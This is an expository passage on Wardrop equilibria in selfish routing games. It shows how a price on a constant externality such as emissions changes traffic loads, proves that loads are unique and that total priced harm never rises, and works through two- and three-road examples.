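# How a price on an externality changes selfish route choice: Wardrop equilibria in routing games

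## Selfish route choice and the priced cost of a road

A nonatomic routing game is a mathematical model of traffic in which many travellers cross a road network, each takes the available route with the lowest cost, and roads become slower as they fill up. "Nonatomic" means that each traveller is a negligible share of the traffic, so adding one driver hardly changes anyone's journey, although adding a thousand does. Transport planners have used such models for decades to forecast how traffic will spread over a city's roads. Game theorists study them because selfish choice often leaves travellers as a group worse off than a coordinated plan would. A charge for a harm that driving causes, such as exhaust emissions, changes which routes have the lowest cost and therefore where the traffic goes.

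### Networks, loads and Wardrop's principle

A network consists of nodes, usually junctions, and edges, usually stretches of road that lead from one node to another. All travellers of one type with the same origin and destination form a commodity, and the amount of traffic in a commodity is its demand. A path is a complete route from origin to destination.

The path flow lists how much of each commodity takes each path. The edge load, written x_e, is the total traffic on edge e across all paths and commodities. The path flow determines the edge loads, but different path flows can produce the same loads. Suppose one unit of traffic has to cross two stages in a row, with a northern and a southern road at each stage. If half the traffic takes the northern road at both stages and the other half takes the southern road at both, all four roads carry a load of 1/2. The loads are the same if everyone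 switches sides between the stages. The list of loads is also far shorter in practice. *Network Models of Route Choice*, from the British mathematical society IMA, mentions real planning networks with about ten thousand nodes and edges and a billion routes in use.

Each edge has a travel time t_e(x_e) that depends only on its own load, is continuous and never falls as the load grows. The graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) gives the formula that planners use most, which multiplies the time on an empty road by 1 + 0.15 × (load ÷ capacity)⁴. Under this formula, a trip takes 1.15 times as long as on an empty road when the load equals capacity, and 3.4 times as long when the load is twice capacity. The travel time of a path is the sum of the times of its edges.

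In 1952 the British traffic researcher John Glen Wardrop proposed that drivers choose routes so that every route in use takes the same time, and a single driver who switched to an unused route would take longer. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) notes that Kohl and the economist Frank Knight had the same idea earlier. Knight called this pattern an equilibrium because no driver can shorten a journey if only that driver switches routes. The modern definition is slightly looser than Wardrop's wording because it lets an unused route tie with the used ones. A Wardrop equilibrium is a flow in which every used path costs no more than any other path for the same commodity. For now, "cost" means only travel time.

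Boyles and colleagues work through a case with realistic numbers. In one hour, 7,000 drivers choose between a long road, which takes 20 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 4,400 vehicles an hour, and a short road, which takes 10 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 2,200. If everyone took the short road, it would be much slower than the long one, so some drivers switch until the two travel times match. This happens with 3,376 drivers on the long road and 3,624 on the short one, when both roads take 21 minutes.

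### Pigou's two roads

Routes can have equal travel times without those times being good. The standard demonstration goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who compared two roads in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. According to McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, Pigou used the roads to support a claim about taxing industries with diminishing returns, not to study traffic. McDonald argues that the claim was wrong, but the two roads became the starting point for the analysis of congestion in the 1950s.

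In the version from *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007), one unit of traffic has to get from one place to another by two roads. The first road always takes time 1. The second takes time x, where x is the traffic on it. The second road never takes longer than the first, and it is quicker whenever any traffic uses the first, so everybody takes the second road and travels for time 1. The empty first road would also take time 1, a tie that Wardrop's wording excludes. The total travel time T, the sum over edges of load multiplied by travel time, is 1.

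Now put only a share x of the traffic on the second road. The total becomes

T = (1 − x) · 1 + x · x = 1 − x + x²,

which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the travellers still need time 1, exactly as before, and the other half need only 1/2. Nobody has lost anything and a quarter of the travel time has gone. But the arrangement does not hold, because everyone on the first road could halve their journey by moving to the second, and as they move the saving disappears.

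Drivers who switch routes consider their own travel time but ignore the delay they cause others. Economists call such a delay an externality, which is a harm or benefit that one person's decision brings to others who had no say in it. In an example from Boyles and colleagues' book, a driver joins a busy motorway to save a minute or two and delays each of the many people behind by a few seconds.

### Putting a price on the harm

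Delay is one externality of driving among several, and an authority may care more about another. Let g_e, the externality factor of edge e, be the number of units of some harm that one traveller causes by using that edge. Let λ be a price per unit of that harm, the same everywhere. Travellers who face the price no longer compare times. They compare priced costs, and the priced cost of an edge is

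t_e(x_e) + λ g_e.

The priced cost of a path is again the sum of the priced costs of its edges. The definition of a Wardrop equilibrium is the same as before, except that priced cost replaces time. The total externality G is the sum over edges of g_e times x_e.

To add a charge to a travel time, both must be in the same unit, which here is time. Correa and Stier-Moses describe the usual conversion, which divides the money by the average value that people put on their time. For example, suppose that carbon dioxide is priced at €100 a tonne, a car emits 150 grams per kilometre and its driver values an hour at €12. The charge for driving ten kilometres is then 15 cents, which affects the choice of route as much as 45 seconds of driving.

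*Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (Griesbach, Harks and colleagues, 2025) shows the range of cases this formula covers. The first interpretation of g_e is emissions, as in the calculation above. The European Union intends to put a carbon price on road transport through its second emissions trading system, which Griesbach and colleagues expect to start in 2028.

The factor can also represent entry to a charged zone. It is then 1 on every edge into the zone and 0 on all others, and λ is the entry fee. A driver who enters twice pays twice, which is how Singapore's scheme worked. Under London's daily charge, a second entry on the same day is free. Whether a driver pays on an edge then depends on whether they have already entered that day, so the charge depends on the whole path, and in general no set of edge factors can reproduce it.

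The third reading comes from tradable credits. An authority issues a fixed number of credits and announces the number g_e that each road requires. Travellers trade credits with each other. Here λ is the market price of a credit, so nobody sets it, but a traveller choosing a route faces the same sum of time and charge.

In all three schemes, a road's charge is proportional to its externality factor, so a road with twice the factor of another has twice the charge, whatever the price. Griesbach and colleagues point out that most earlier work on tolls lets the authority set each road's charge separately, which gives it far more control than a carbon price does. They also let the factor vary by type of traveller, so that a lorry can count for more than an electric car on the same road, whereas a single g_e per edge treats everybody on a road alike.

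The delay a traveller causes others depends on the load, so a constant factor cannot represent it. If one more traveller enters edge e, the travel time there rises by t_e'(x_e), the slope of the travel-time function, and this affects x_e people. The harm is therefore x_e t_e'(x_e). On Pigou's second road it equals x, so it is 0 when the road is empty and 1 when everyone is on it. A charge of exactly this amount is called a marginal-cost toll and needs separate treatment. In what follows, g_e is a constant unless stated otherwise.

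### The Beckmann potential

Finding an equilibrium by trial and error is easy with two roads and hopeless with ten thousand. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, supplied the tool that makes large networks manageable, a single function whose lowest points are the equilibria. For travel times without a price it is

Φ(x) = Σ_e ∫ t_e(z) dz, with each integral running from z = 0 to z = x_e.

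If travellers enter an empty road one after another and we record each one's travel time at the moment of entry, the recorded times add up to that road's integral in this sum. Total travel time instead assigns every traveller the time on the road once all of them have entered. For Pigou's roads, Φ = (1 − x) + x²/2, which falls until x = 1, the selfish outcome, while total travel time starts rising after x = 1/2.

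Why should the minimum of Φ be an equilibrium? Suppose it were not. Then some traffic uses a path p although another path q, open to the same commodity, takes less time. Move a small amount ε of that traffic from p to q. Every edge that lies on q but not on p gains load ε, which adds about ε t_e(x_e) to Φ. Every edge on p but not on q loses load ε, which takes away about ε t_e(x_e). Edges on both paths keep their load. Altogether Φ changes by about

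ε × (time of q − time of p),

and this is negative. So Φ was not at its minimum after all.

The converse, that every equilibrium minimises Φ, uses the assumption that travel times never fall as loads rise. This makes Φ convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate dips in which to get stuck. At an equilibrium, no small shift of traffic lowers Φ to first order, and for a convex function this rules out a lower value anywhere else. Roughgarden adds that an equilibrium always exists, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of flows has a minimum. (When times strictly increase with load, the minimum also fixes the load on every edge.)

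Boyles and colleagues find it unsatisfying to leave Φ without a physical meaning, so they compare it to potential energy. In their analogy, each path repels travellers with a force equal to its travel time. Traffic moves from paths with stronger repulsion to paths with weaker repulsion and comes to rest where the energy is lowest.

A constant externality factor hardly complicates any of this. Replace t_e(z) by t_e(z) + λ g_e inside the integral. The new term does not depend on z, so integrating it from 0 to x_e gives λ g_e x_e, and summing over edges gives λ times the total externality. The equilibria at price λ are therefore exactly the minimisers of

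Φ + λG.

When selfish travellers face the price λ, their equilibrium minimises Φ + λG. A society weighing travel time against harm at the rate λ would instead minimise T + λG. Φ and T generally have different minimisers, so a charge on emissions corrects the inefficiency in Pigou's example only by coincidence.

The potential's form, Φ + λG, also depends on g_e being constant. Griesbach and colleagues give an example in which the externality per traveller equals the load. The total externality of such an edge is x_e², but integrating the externality per traveller gives only x_e²/2, so the potential no longer has this form.

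### What the model assumes

The model assumes fixed demand, so everybody travels by car however high the price and can change only their route. Real drivers also take the train or stay at home. Correa and Stier-Moses describe an extension with elastic demand, in which the number of trips falls as the cheapest route becomes more expensive. Without this extension, the model can leave out a large part of a charge's effect.

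The model assumes that travellers know the travel time and the charge on every road, and that they switch routes for any saving. Boyles and colleagues defend this assumption for commuters, who make the same trip every day, but not for tourists near a national park. Even commuters do not always switch, though. After a closed road reopens, some drivers stay on the detour they have got used to, which suggests that people switch only when the saving is large enough. The model also assumes that everyone values time at the same rate, unless separate commodities represent the differences.

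Loads and travel times in the model describe a steady state over some period, such as a morning peak, and this is probably its least realistic assumption. In the case with 7,000 drivers, the short road carries 3,624 vehicles in an hour, which is impossible on a real road with its capacity of 2,200. Boyles and colleagues read the load as the number of vehicles that *want* to use the road, and the formula as an approximation of the delay from queueing. But a real queue forms upstream of the bottleneck and can spread back onto other roads, whereas in the model each road's time depends only on its own load. Models that follow traffic minute by minute handle this better, but they need much more data, and some have no equilibrium or several, so planners still use static models.

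### A two-road example with a charge

The smallest example in which a price can affect route choice has two parallel roads, only one of which carries the harm. The demand is 2. Road 1 goes through a town centre, takes time 1 + x₁ and has externality factor 1. Road 2 is a bypass that takes time 2 + x₂ and has externality factor 0. The priced costs are 1 + x₁ + λ and 2 + x₂.

Take λ = 0 first. If everyone drove through the centre, the trip would take 3 while the empty bypass took 2, so some traffic uses the bypass. If everyone took the bypass, it would take 4 against 1. Both roads are therefore in use and their times are equal:

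1 + x₁ = 2 + x₂, with x₁ + x₂ = 2.

The solution is x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5, and both roads take time 2.5. Minimizing the potential gives the same solution, since substituting x₂ = 2 − x₁ turns Φ into x₁² − 3x₁ + 6, which is smallest at x₁ = 1.5. The total travel time is T = 2 × 2.5 = 5, and the total externality is G = 1.5, all of it from the traffic through the centre.

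## Why the load on every road is unique at a given price

In the example with the town road and the bypass, the two roads cost the same at price λ when 1 + x₁ + λ = 2 + x₂. Moving traffic into the town raises the left side and lowers the right side, so only one split can balance them. A city has thousands of such conditions at once, and it is not obvious that only one traffic pattern satisfies them all. If the same carbon price could lead to either of two patterns, one cleaner than the other, nobody could predict its effect on emissions. Boyles and colleagues raise the same worry about road building, because planners who rank projects by predicted traffic would not know which prediction to use.

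If every road gets strictly slower as its load grows, each road has only one possible equilibrium load at a given price. Two short proofs show this. The first uses the potential, and the second works directly with costs, which makes it easier to see when uniqueness can fail.

### First proof: a bowl with one lowest point

The equilibria at price λ are the flows that minimise Φ + λG. A function is strictly convex if its value halfway between any two different points is below the average of its values at those points. Each road's contribution to Φ + λG has slope t_e(x_e) + λg_e, which strictly increases with the load x_e, so the contribution is strictly convex in x_e. Φ + λG is the sum of these contributions, so it is strictly convex in the whole list of loads.

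Suppose two equilibria had different loads, x and y. If half of each commodity follows the first equilibrium and half follows the second, everyone still reaches their destination, and the loads are (x + y)/2. By strict convexity, Φ + λG is lower at these loads than the average of its values at x and y. But both of those values are the minimum, so this is impossible, and x and y must be the same.

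In the two-road example, Φ + λG equals x₁² − (3 − λ)x₁ + 6. The price λ changes the coefficient of x₁ but not the x₁² term, which makes the curve bend upward. A higher price therefore moves the curve's lowest point, which is at x₁ = 1 when λ = 1, but the curve still has only one lowest point.

Boyles and colleagues prove that the loads are unique when the slope of each road's travel time is positive at every load. The formula that planners use most fails this condition only on an empty road, where its slope is zero. But it is still strictly increasing, which is enough to make the loads unique.

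### Second proof: adding two inequalities

Write c_e(x_e) for the priced cost of edge e. Take an equilibrium with loads x and freeze every road's cost at its equilibrium value. At these frozen costs everybody is already on a cheapest path, so no rerouting can reduce the total that travellers pay. For any other feasible loads y, therefore,

Σ_e c_e(x_e)(y_e − x_e) ≥ 0.

A condition of this form is called a variational inequality. Griesbach and colleagues credit the traffic theorist M. J. Smith with the result that it holds for all feasible y exactly when x is an equilibrium. If y is an equilibrium too, the inequality also holds with x and y swapped. Adding the two and reversing the sign gives

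Σ_e (c_e(x_e) − c_e(y_e))(x_e − y_e) ≤ 0.

The charge λg_e is part of both costs, so it cancels:

Σ_e (t_e(x_e) − t_e(y_e))(x_e − y_e) ≤ 0.

Each road contributes the product of two brackets to this sum. Both brackets are positive if the road has more traffic in x than in y, and both are negative if it has less, so the product is positive unless the loads agree, when it is zero. Since the sum cannot be positive, the loads agree on every road.

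The loads would still be unique if an authority put an arbitrary fixed toll on each road, because the cancellation does not require charges to be proportional to an externality factor.

The load on each road may not be unique if the charge falls as the road fills up. Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between two identical roads, each with travel time x and a charge of 2(1 − x) when its load is x. The priced cost of a road is then 2 − x, which falls as its load rises. There are three equilibria: all traffic on the first road, all traffic on the second, and an even split.

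If some travel times stay flat as the load grows, each product in the last inequality is still at least zero, so all of them must be zero. On every road, then, either the loads or the travel times agree, and equal loads give equal travel times. The travel times are therefore unique even when the loads are not. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) reaches the same conclusion for a single origin and destination, using a second minimisation problem whose only solution is the list of travel times. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2026) treats the result as classical.

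Griesbach and colleagues give an example showing that the loads can fail to be unique when travel times are constant. One road always takes time 1 and has externality factor 0. The other always takes time 0 and has factor 1. At λ = 1, travel time plus λ times the externality factor equals 1 on both roads, so every split of the demand d is an equilibrium, and the total externality can be anything from 0 to d. The sum T + λG is d in all of these equilibria, but the model does not determine how much of it is time and how much is externality.

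The equilibrium can be unique even if one road is flat, as in Pigou's example. There, the inequality fixes the load on the other road, and the remaining traffic must take the flat one.

### Which drivers make up the load

Knowing how many vehicles use a road does not tell us whose they are. In Boyles and colleagues' version of the earlier two-stage network, 60 drivers choose between an upper and a lower road at each stage. The equilibrium loads are 30 and 30 at the first stage, then 40 on the upper road and 20 on the lower road at the second. At least two patterns of path flows fit these loads:

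| Route | Drivers in pattern A | Drivers in pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| upper, then upper | 20 | 30 |
| upper, then lower | 10 | 0 |
| lower, then upper | 20 | 10 |
| lower, then lower | 10 | 20 |

Any mixture of A and B also fits, so there are infinitely many equilibrium path flows. The first proof still holds because the potential is strictly convex in loads but stays the same when drivers swap routes without changing any load.

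Suppose these costs include an equal charge on each of the two upper roads. Drivers make 70 payments in each pattern, so revenue is the same. But in pattern A, 20 drivers pay twice and 10 pay nothing, while in pattern B, 30 pay twice and 20 pay nothing. The model therefore predicts how much money the charge raises, but not how much each driver pays.

Each commodity's share of a road can also be undetermined. In another of the textbook's examples, 40 vehicles with one origin and destination and 120 with another share a stretch that has two parallel roads, with equilibrium loads of 40 and 120. These loads result if the smaller group takes the first road and the larger group takes the second. They also result if a quarter of each group takes the first road, which puts 10 vehicles from the smaller group and 30 from the larger on it.

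This can matter for the harm itself. A car emits more at the start of a trip, while its engine is cold, so the actual emissions on a road depend on where its drivers started, which a constant g_e leaves out.

To pick one pattern, planners usually choose the path flows with the highest entropy, which are the flows that could arise in the most ways if drivers chose independently among equally good routes. In the examples above, they are pattern A and the split of one to three. Maximizing entropy implies a simpler rule, proportionality, under which drivers who face the same two alternatives split in the same ratio wherever they come from. Boyles and colleagues report that a model of the Chicago region has over 93 million equally fast paths at equilibrium. Even after the road loads and demands are fixed, more than 90 million degrees of freedom remain in the path flows, and proportionality cuts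 them to 91. They also say there is hardly any research on whether real drivers split this way.

### Vehicles that emit different amounts

If every vehicle on a road causes the same harm, the total externality G depends only on the loads, so it is unique. If lorries emit more than cars, G also depends on which vehicles use which road, and that may not be unique. Even so, G is unique at every price above zero.

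All equilibria at price λ minimise Φ + λG, so Φ + λG has the same value in all of them. The charge term is still linear in the flows, so the first proof applies and the loads are unique. Since Φ depends only on the loads, it is also the same in all equilibria. Therefore λG is the same in all of them, and so is G when λ > 0.

At λ = 0, G may be undetermined. Suppose that one unit of lorries and one unit of electric cars choose between a town road and a bypass, each with a travel time equal to its load. Each unit of lorries on the town road causes one unit of harm, and no other traffic causes any. Without a price, each road carries one unit of traffic, but the mix of lorries and cars on each is not fixed, so G can be anything from 0 to 1. With any positive price, however small, lorry drivers prefer the bypass when the two travel times are equal. All the lorries then take the bypass and all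 the cars take the town road, so G is 0, while the loads and the total travel time are the same as before.

### Drivers who weigh the charge differently

A charge of one euro is worth more minutes to a driver with little money than to a rich one. Suppose drivers of type i multiply the charge by a weight w_i, so that their priced cost on road e is t_e(x_e) + w_i λg_e. The second proof still shows that the loads are unique. Each type's charge on a road is the same in both equilibria, so it cancels, and the road's cost differs between them by t_e(x_e) − t_e(y_e) for every type. Adding the inequalities for all types therefore gives the same sum as before.

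This argument works for any number of types. *Bicriteria Traffic Assignment* (2026) studies costs of this form with infinitely many possible weights, and the charge cancels for each of them. *The Uniqueness Property for Networks with Several Origin-Destination Pairs* (Meunier and Pradeau, 2012) cites a more general result by Altman and Kameda that loads are unique whenever the types' costs on each road differ only by constants.

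The first proof also applies to this case. *Stability and bifurcations in transportation networks with heterogeneous users* (Cianfanelli, Como and Toso, 2022) gives the potential, which is convex and equals Φ plus all the charges, each multiplied by the weight of the type that pays it.

The weights weaken the result about G, however, because the argument now fixes only the *weighted* sum of harm. If the harm per vehicle depends only on the road, G is still unique, because the unique loads determine it. But suppose that some drivers have cars that emit twice as much as everyone else's, and that these drivers also value their time twice as highly. The charge in minutes is then the same for both groups, so either group can fill the places on the dirty road. Total emissions depend on which group does, so they need not be unique.

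### When travel times differ by type

Uniqueness can fail completely if congestion itself affects types differently, as when crowding slows lorries more than cars. In an example from Meunier and Pradeau, 3 units of class 1 traffic and 4 units of class 2 traffic travel from o to d through a network with two other junctions, u and v. In the table, x is the total load on a road, and a dash marks a road that is too costly for that class ever to use.

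| Road | Cost for class 1 | Cost for class 2 | Load in equilibrium A | Load in equilibrium B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o to u | x | 5x | 3 | 2 |
| o to v | – | x | 0 | 2 |
| u to v | x + 18 | – | 3 | 0 |
| u to d | – | x | 0 | 2 |
| v to d | x | 5x | 3 | 2 |
| o to d | 7x | x + 10 | 4 | 3 |

In equilibrium A, all of class 1 travels through u and then v, at a cost of 3 + 21 + 3 = 27. The direct road would cost them 28. All of class 2 takes the direct road at a cost of 14, whereas a trip through u or through v would cost 15.

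In equilibrium B, class 1 takes the direct road for 21, because the way through u and v would come to 22. Half of class 2 travels through u and half through v. Each of these routes comes to 12 for class 2, while the direct road would come to 13.

Everyone is better off in B, where the cost is 21 instead of 27 for class 1 and 12 instead of 14 for class 2. But travellers in A have no reason to switch routes, since anyone who switches alone faces a higher cost.

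The direct road shows where the second proof breaks down. From A to B, its total load falls from 4 to 3, so its cost to class 1 falls from 28 to 21, while class 1's own traffic on it rises from 0 to 3. The change in cost times the change in traffic is −7 × 3 = −21. Summed over both classes and all roads, these products come to −14, and because the sum is negative, the proof reaches no contradiction. If the classes' costs differ only by constants, the sum cannot be negative. The change in a road's cost is then the same for both classes, so their products add up to that change times the change in *total* load, which is never negative.

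### Charges that grow with the load

Fixed charges leave the loads unique even if drivers value money differently, but uniqueness is not guaranteed when charges depend on the load. According to Cianfanelli and colleagues, a potential exists if, on the roads that two routes share, costs rise with load at the same rate for every type of driver. A fixed charge meets this condition because it does not rise with load, whereas a charge that does makes costs rise faster for drivers who care more about money.

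Their paper describes a three-population game with several equilibria, and its costs can be read as such a charge. Travellers go north or south. Each way begins with a road whose travel time is 19 plus its load, then forks into a free road, with travel time 21 plus its load, and a tolled road, with travel time equal to its load. Population 1 has 1.2 units of traffic, uses only the tolled roads and pays a fixed toll of 19. Populations 2 and 3 have one unit each and pay a toll of 19 times the tolled road's load. Population 2 chooses between the tolled road in the north and the free road in the south, and population 3 chooses between the free road in the north and the tolled road in the south.

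In one equilibrium, population 1 goes north and the others go south:

| Population | Cost of its route | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 41 |
| 2 | 43 | 44.2 |
| 3 | 41 | 41.2 |

The network is symmetric, so swapping everybody to the other side gives a second equilibrium. The first road in the north carries 1.2 units in one equilibrium and 2 in the other.

Cianfanelli and colleagues simulated which equilibrium drivers would reach if they kept revising their routes, mostly towards cheaper ones but with some random error. When the errors were large, the traffic settled into the same pattern from both starting points they tried. Below a critical level of error, there were two stable patterns, and the starting point determined which one emerged. The game also has a third equilibrium, in which every population splits between its two routes, but the simulated traffic moved away from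 it when the level of error was low.

### Networks where uniqueness always holds

In some networks, the loads are unique however much the types' costs differ, as long as each cost strictly increases with the total load on the road. The simplest case is a set of parallel roads. Suppose there were two equilibria with different loads. Some roads would carry more traffic in the second, so at least one type must have moved some of its traffic onto one of these busier roads from a road that did not get busier. This type used the old road in the first equilibrium, so that road cost it no more than the other one did. In the second equilibrium, the busier road costs this type more than before and the old road costs no more than before. The old road is therefore strictly better for this type, which contradicts its use of the busier road in equilibrium.

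Cianfanelli and Como (2019), in *On stability of users equilibria in heterogeneous routing games*, use the term "essential uniqueness" when the total load on each road is unique but each population's share of it can vary. In their example, two populations of one unit each choose between two roads. At load x, road 1 costs the first population x + 1 and the second 2x, while road 2 costs the first 2x and the second x + 1. With one unit of traffic on each road, both roads cost everyone 2, so any mix of the populations that keeps those loads is an equilibrium.

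In 2005, Igal Milchtaich identified all the networks with one origin and one destination in which total loads are always unique. They consist of pieces joined end to end, and the routes within each piece run nearly in parallel. In every other such network, some choice of costs produces equilibria with different loads.

Meunier and Pradeau extended this work to several origins and destinations. On a ring road with traffic in both directions, uniqueness always holds if no stretch, in either direction, belongs to the routes of more than two origin-destination pairs. No ring with more than four pairs can meet this condition. They also showed that a network has unique loads for every choice of origins and destinations exactly when it has no loop of three or more roads. This leaves only tree-shaped networks, possibly with parallel roads between neighbouring junctions. A single city block is a loop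 of four roads, so the shape of a real city's network practically never guarantees uniqueness, which has to come from the costs instead.

### Recent results for several populations

Two papers from 2026 look for conditions on the costs instead. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* models human drivers who share the roads with autonomous cars that choose routes to reduce the total cost to everyone. Although the two groups respond to different costs, the paper again uses a pair of variational inequalities to prove that the total load on each road is unique in its model. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* finds that the travel times on every road are unique, even though the split between regular and priority users may vary.

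*Distributed Hessian–Riemannian flow for multi-population wardrop equilibrium* (Bakaryan, Aoun and colleagues, 2026) proves the stronger result that each population's own load on each road is unique. It assumes strict monotonicity, meaning that the sum in the second proof, taken over populations as well as roads, is positive for any two different flows.

The ordinary model does not meet this demanding condition. If all populations have the same cost, and this cost depends only on the total load, one population can replace another on a road without changing any cost, so the sum is zero. Bakaryan and colleagues' first numerical test has costs of this kind, so their theorem does not apply to it, although the total loads there are unique by the usual argument.

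The second test, with cars and trucks, does meet the condition. A road's cost to a car is the car load plus the truck load, and its cost to a truck is half the car load plus one and a half times the truck load. If the car load on a road changes by a and the truck load by b, the road contributes a² + 1.5ab + 1.5b² to the sum. This is positive unless a and b are both zero, so the equilibrium determines how many cars and how many trucks use each road.

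## What must fall, and what may rise, when the price goes up

When travel times strictly increase with load, the price determines the load on every road, and therefore the total externality G and the total travel time T. If the externality factors are constant, a higher price can never raise G. It can raise or lower the load on a particular road, T, and even the sum of each traveller's travel time and charges.

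### The two-road example at every price

In the example with the town road and the bypass, setting the two priced costs equal shows that the town road carries

x₁ = (3 − λ)/2

until the price reaches 3, when it is empty. Higher prices change nothing, because nobody is left to pay them. Up to that point the total travel time is T = 5 − λ/2 + λ²/2.

| Price λ | Total externality G (= x₁) | Total travel time T | Potential Φ | Cost per traveller, with charge |
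|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 4.875 | 3.8125 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

As the price rises, G only falls, while T falls a little and then rises. Without a price, both roads take 2.5, so a driver who moves from the town road to the bypass loses no time. The move speeds up the 1.5 units of traffic in town and slows down only the 0.5 units on the bypass, so T falls. At higher prices, the drivers who switch accept a longer trip to avoid the charge, and fewer people remain in town to benefit. These effects balance at λ = 1/2, and beyond that T rises. At λ = 1, T is back at 5, so this price removes a third of the harm without increasing total travel time.

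T falls at first only because the road that causes the harm is also the one too many drivers choose. If the bypass caused the harm instead, the charge would push even more traffic into town, and T would rise from the start, reaching 6 at λ = 1, when the bypass is empty.

### Why the total externality cannot rise

Griesbach and colleagues prove the result about G for any network, using only the fact that the equilibria at price λ are the flows that minimise Φ + λG. Take two prices λ₁ < λ₂, and let x be an equilibrium at the lower price and y an equilibrium at the higher one. Each flow does at least as well as the other at its own price:

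Φ(x) + λ₁G(x) ≤ Φ(y) + λ₁G(y),

Φ(y) + λ₂G(y) ≤ Φ(x) + λ₂G(x).

Adding the two inequalities cancels Φ(x) and Φ(y). What remains is

(λ₂ − λ₁)(G(y) − G(x)) ≤ 0,

and since λ₂ − λ₁ is positive, G(y) cannot exceed G(x). The first inequality then gives Φ(x) − Φ(y) ≤ λ₁(G(y) − G(x)) ≤ 0, so Φ cannot fall when the price rises.

The same two inequalities also limit how much Φ rises:

λ₁(G(x) − G(y)) ≤ Φ(y) − Φ(x) ≤ λ₂(G(x) − G(y)).

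Each unit of harm avoided therefore adds between λ₁ and λ₂ to the potential. In the two-road example, raising the price from 0 to 1 lowers G by 0.5 and raises Φ by 0.25, which is between 0 and 0.5.

The proof holds even when the loads are not unique. In the earlier example with constant travel times of 1 and 0, G can be anything from zero to the whole demand when λ = 1. But at any lower price everybody takes the dirty road, and at any higher price nobody does, so G still never rises when the price goes up.

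If travel times do strictly increase with load, a higher price either lowers G or leaves the load on every road unchanged. Suppose G were the same at both prices. The two inequalities would then imply that Φ is the same too, so y would also minimise Φ + λ₁G. This would make y an equilibrium at the lower price, and because equilibrium loads are unique, y would have the same loads as x.

The result also holds when people can choose not to drive. Griesbach and colleagues point out that an extra option with its own cost can represent taking the train or staying at home. Mathematically, this option is just another route, so the proof covers it.

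T can fall while Φ rises, as it does in the table between λ = 0 and λ = 1/2. But if every road's travel time is a constant times the same power of its load, T is a fixed multiple of Φ, and a higher price can never reduce T. Milchtaich (2006), in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*, notes that in this case selfish drivers minimise the total travel time without any charge.

### Which roads lose traffic

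Suppose an authority charges for a single road. The externality factor is 1 on that road and 0 everywhere else, so G is the road's load. Raising the toll therefore cannot increase the road's traffic. Drivers who avoid the toll crowd other roads and may push some of the people there onto the tolled one, but the proof shows that this never adds more traffic than the toll removes. The result also holds if other roads already have fixed tolls, since these only add constants to the travel times.

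With a price on several roads at once, a road can gain traffic even though its own charge goes up. Suppose a trip on the long bypass emits 2 units and a trip through town emits 1. With a price λ on emissions, the costs are 1 + x₁ + λ in town and 2 + x₂ + 2λ on the bypass, which are equal when x₁ = (3 + λ)/2. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the town road gains traffic until it carries everybody, and emissions fall from 2.5 to 2.

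A road can also gain traffic at first and lose it later as the price rises. Suppose three units of traffic choose among three parallel roads, each with a travel time equal to its load, and the roads have externality factors of 0, 1 and 3.

| Price λ | Load on road with factor 0 | Load on road with factor 1 | Load on road with factor 3 | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.68 |
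| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Up to λ = 0.6, the middle road gains more drivers from the dirtiest road than it loses to the clean one. Once the dirtiest road is empty, the middle road can only lose. (Travel times here are proportional to load, so this is an instance of the exception above, and T rises throughout.)

### Harms without a price of their own

The theorem covers only the harm that is priced. In the long bypass example, suppose the authority charges for entering the town instead of for emissions. At a fee of 1, the town road's load falls from 1.5 to 1, as the authority intended. But the drivers who leave it take the dirtier bypass, so emissions rise from 2.5 to 3.

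The proof works for any constant charge per path, so it also covers a daily charge like London's, which depends on the whole path. A higher fee therefore cannot increase the number of travellers who enter the zone. The proof gives no guarantee about emissions inside or outside the zone.

Griesbach and colleagues show that if an authority prices both harms and raises the prices in the same proportion, the sum of the harms, each weighted by its price, cannot rise, although one of the harms still can. Suppose the price of entering the town is always twice the price of a unit of emissions. The entry fee then outweighs the emissions charge, and x₁ is (3 − λ)/2, where λ is the price of emissions. As λ goes from 0 to 1, entries fall from 1.5 to 1 and emissions rise from 2.5 to 3, even though emissions have become more expensive. The weighted sum, emissions plus twice the entries, falls from 5.5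 to 5.

Total harm can even rise under a single price if some drivers do not pay the charge themselves. In one example, roads A, B and C have externality factors 0, 1 and 4, and each road's travel time equals its load. One unit of commuters chooses between A and B. Two units of people in company cars choose between A and C, and they consider only travel time because their employers pay the charge.

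Without a price, each road carries one unit. All the commuters are on B, the company cars split evenly between A and C, and G is 1 + 4 = 5. At λ = 1.5, all the commuters have moved to A. The extra traffic there pushes some of the company cars to C, until A and C both carry 1.5 units. G is now 4 × 1.5 = 6.

The theorem still holds here, but for a weighted sum of harm. In the model of Griesbach and colleagues, the weight a driver gives to the charge is part of the externality factor, so the sum that cannot rise counts each driver's harm in proportion to this weight. Here it includes only the commuters' harm, which falls from 1 to 0, because the people in company cars don't pay the charge themselves. If they did, none of them would use C at λ = 1.5, and total harm would be only 0.75.

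### Braess's paradox

In all the examples with two or three parallel roads, travellers end up with a higher total of time and charges, but this is not inevitable. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can make everybody's trip longer, even though nobody has to use it. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is an English translation of his original article.

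Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, use a version with simple numbers. One unit of traffic travels from o to d through a network with two other junctions, u and v:

| Road | Travel time |
|---|---|
| o to u | its load |
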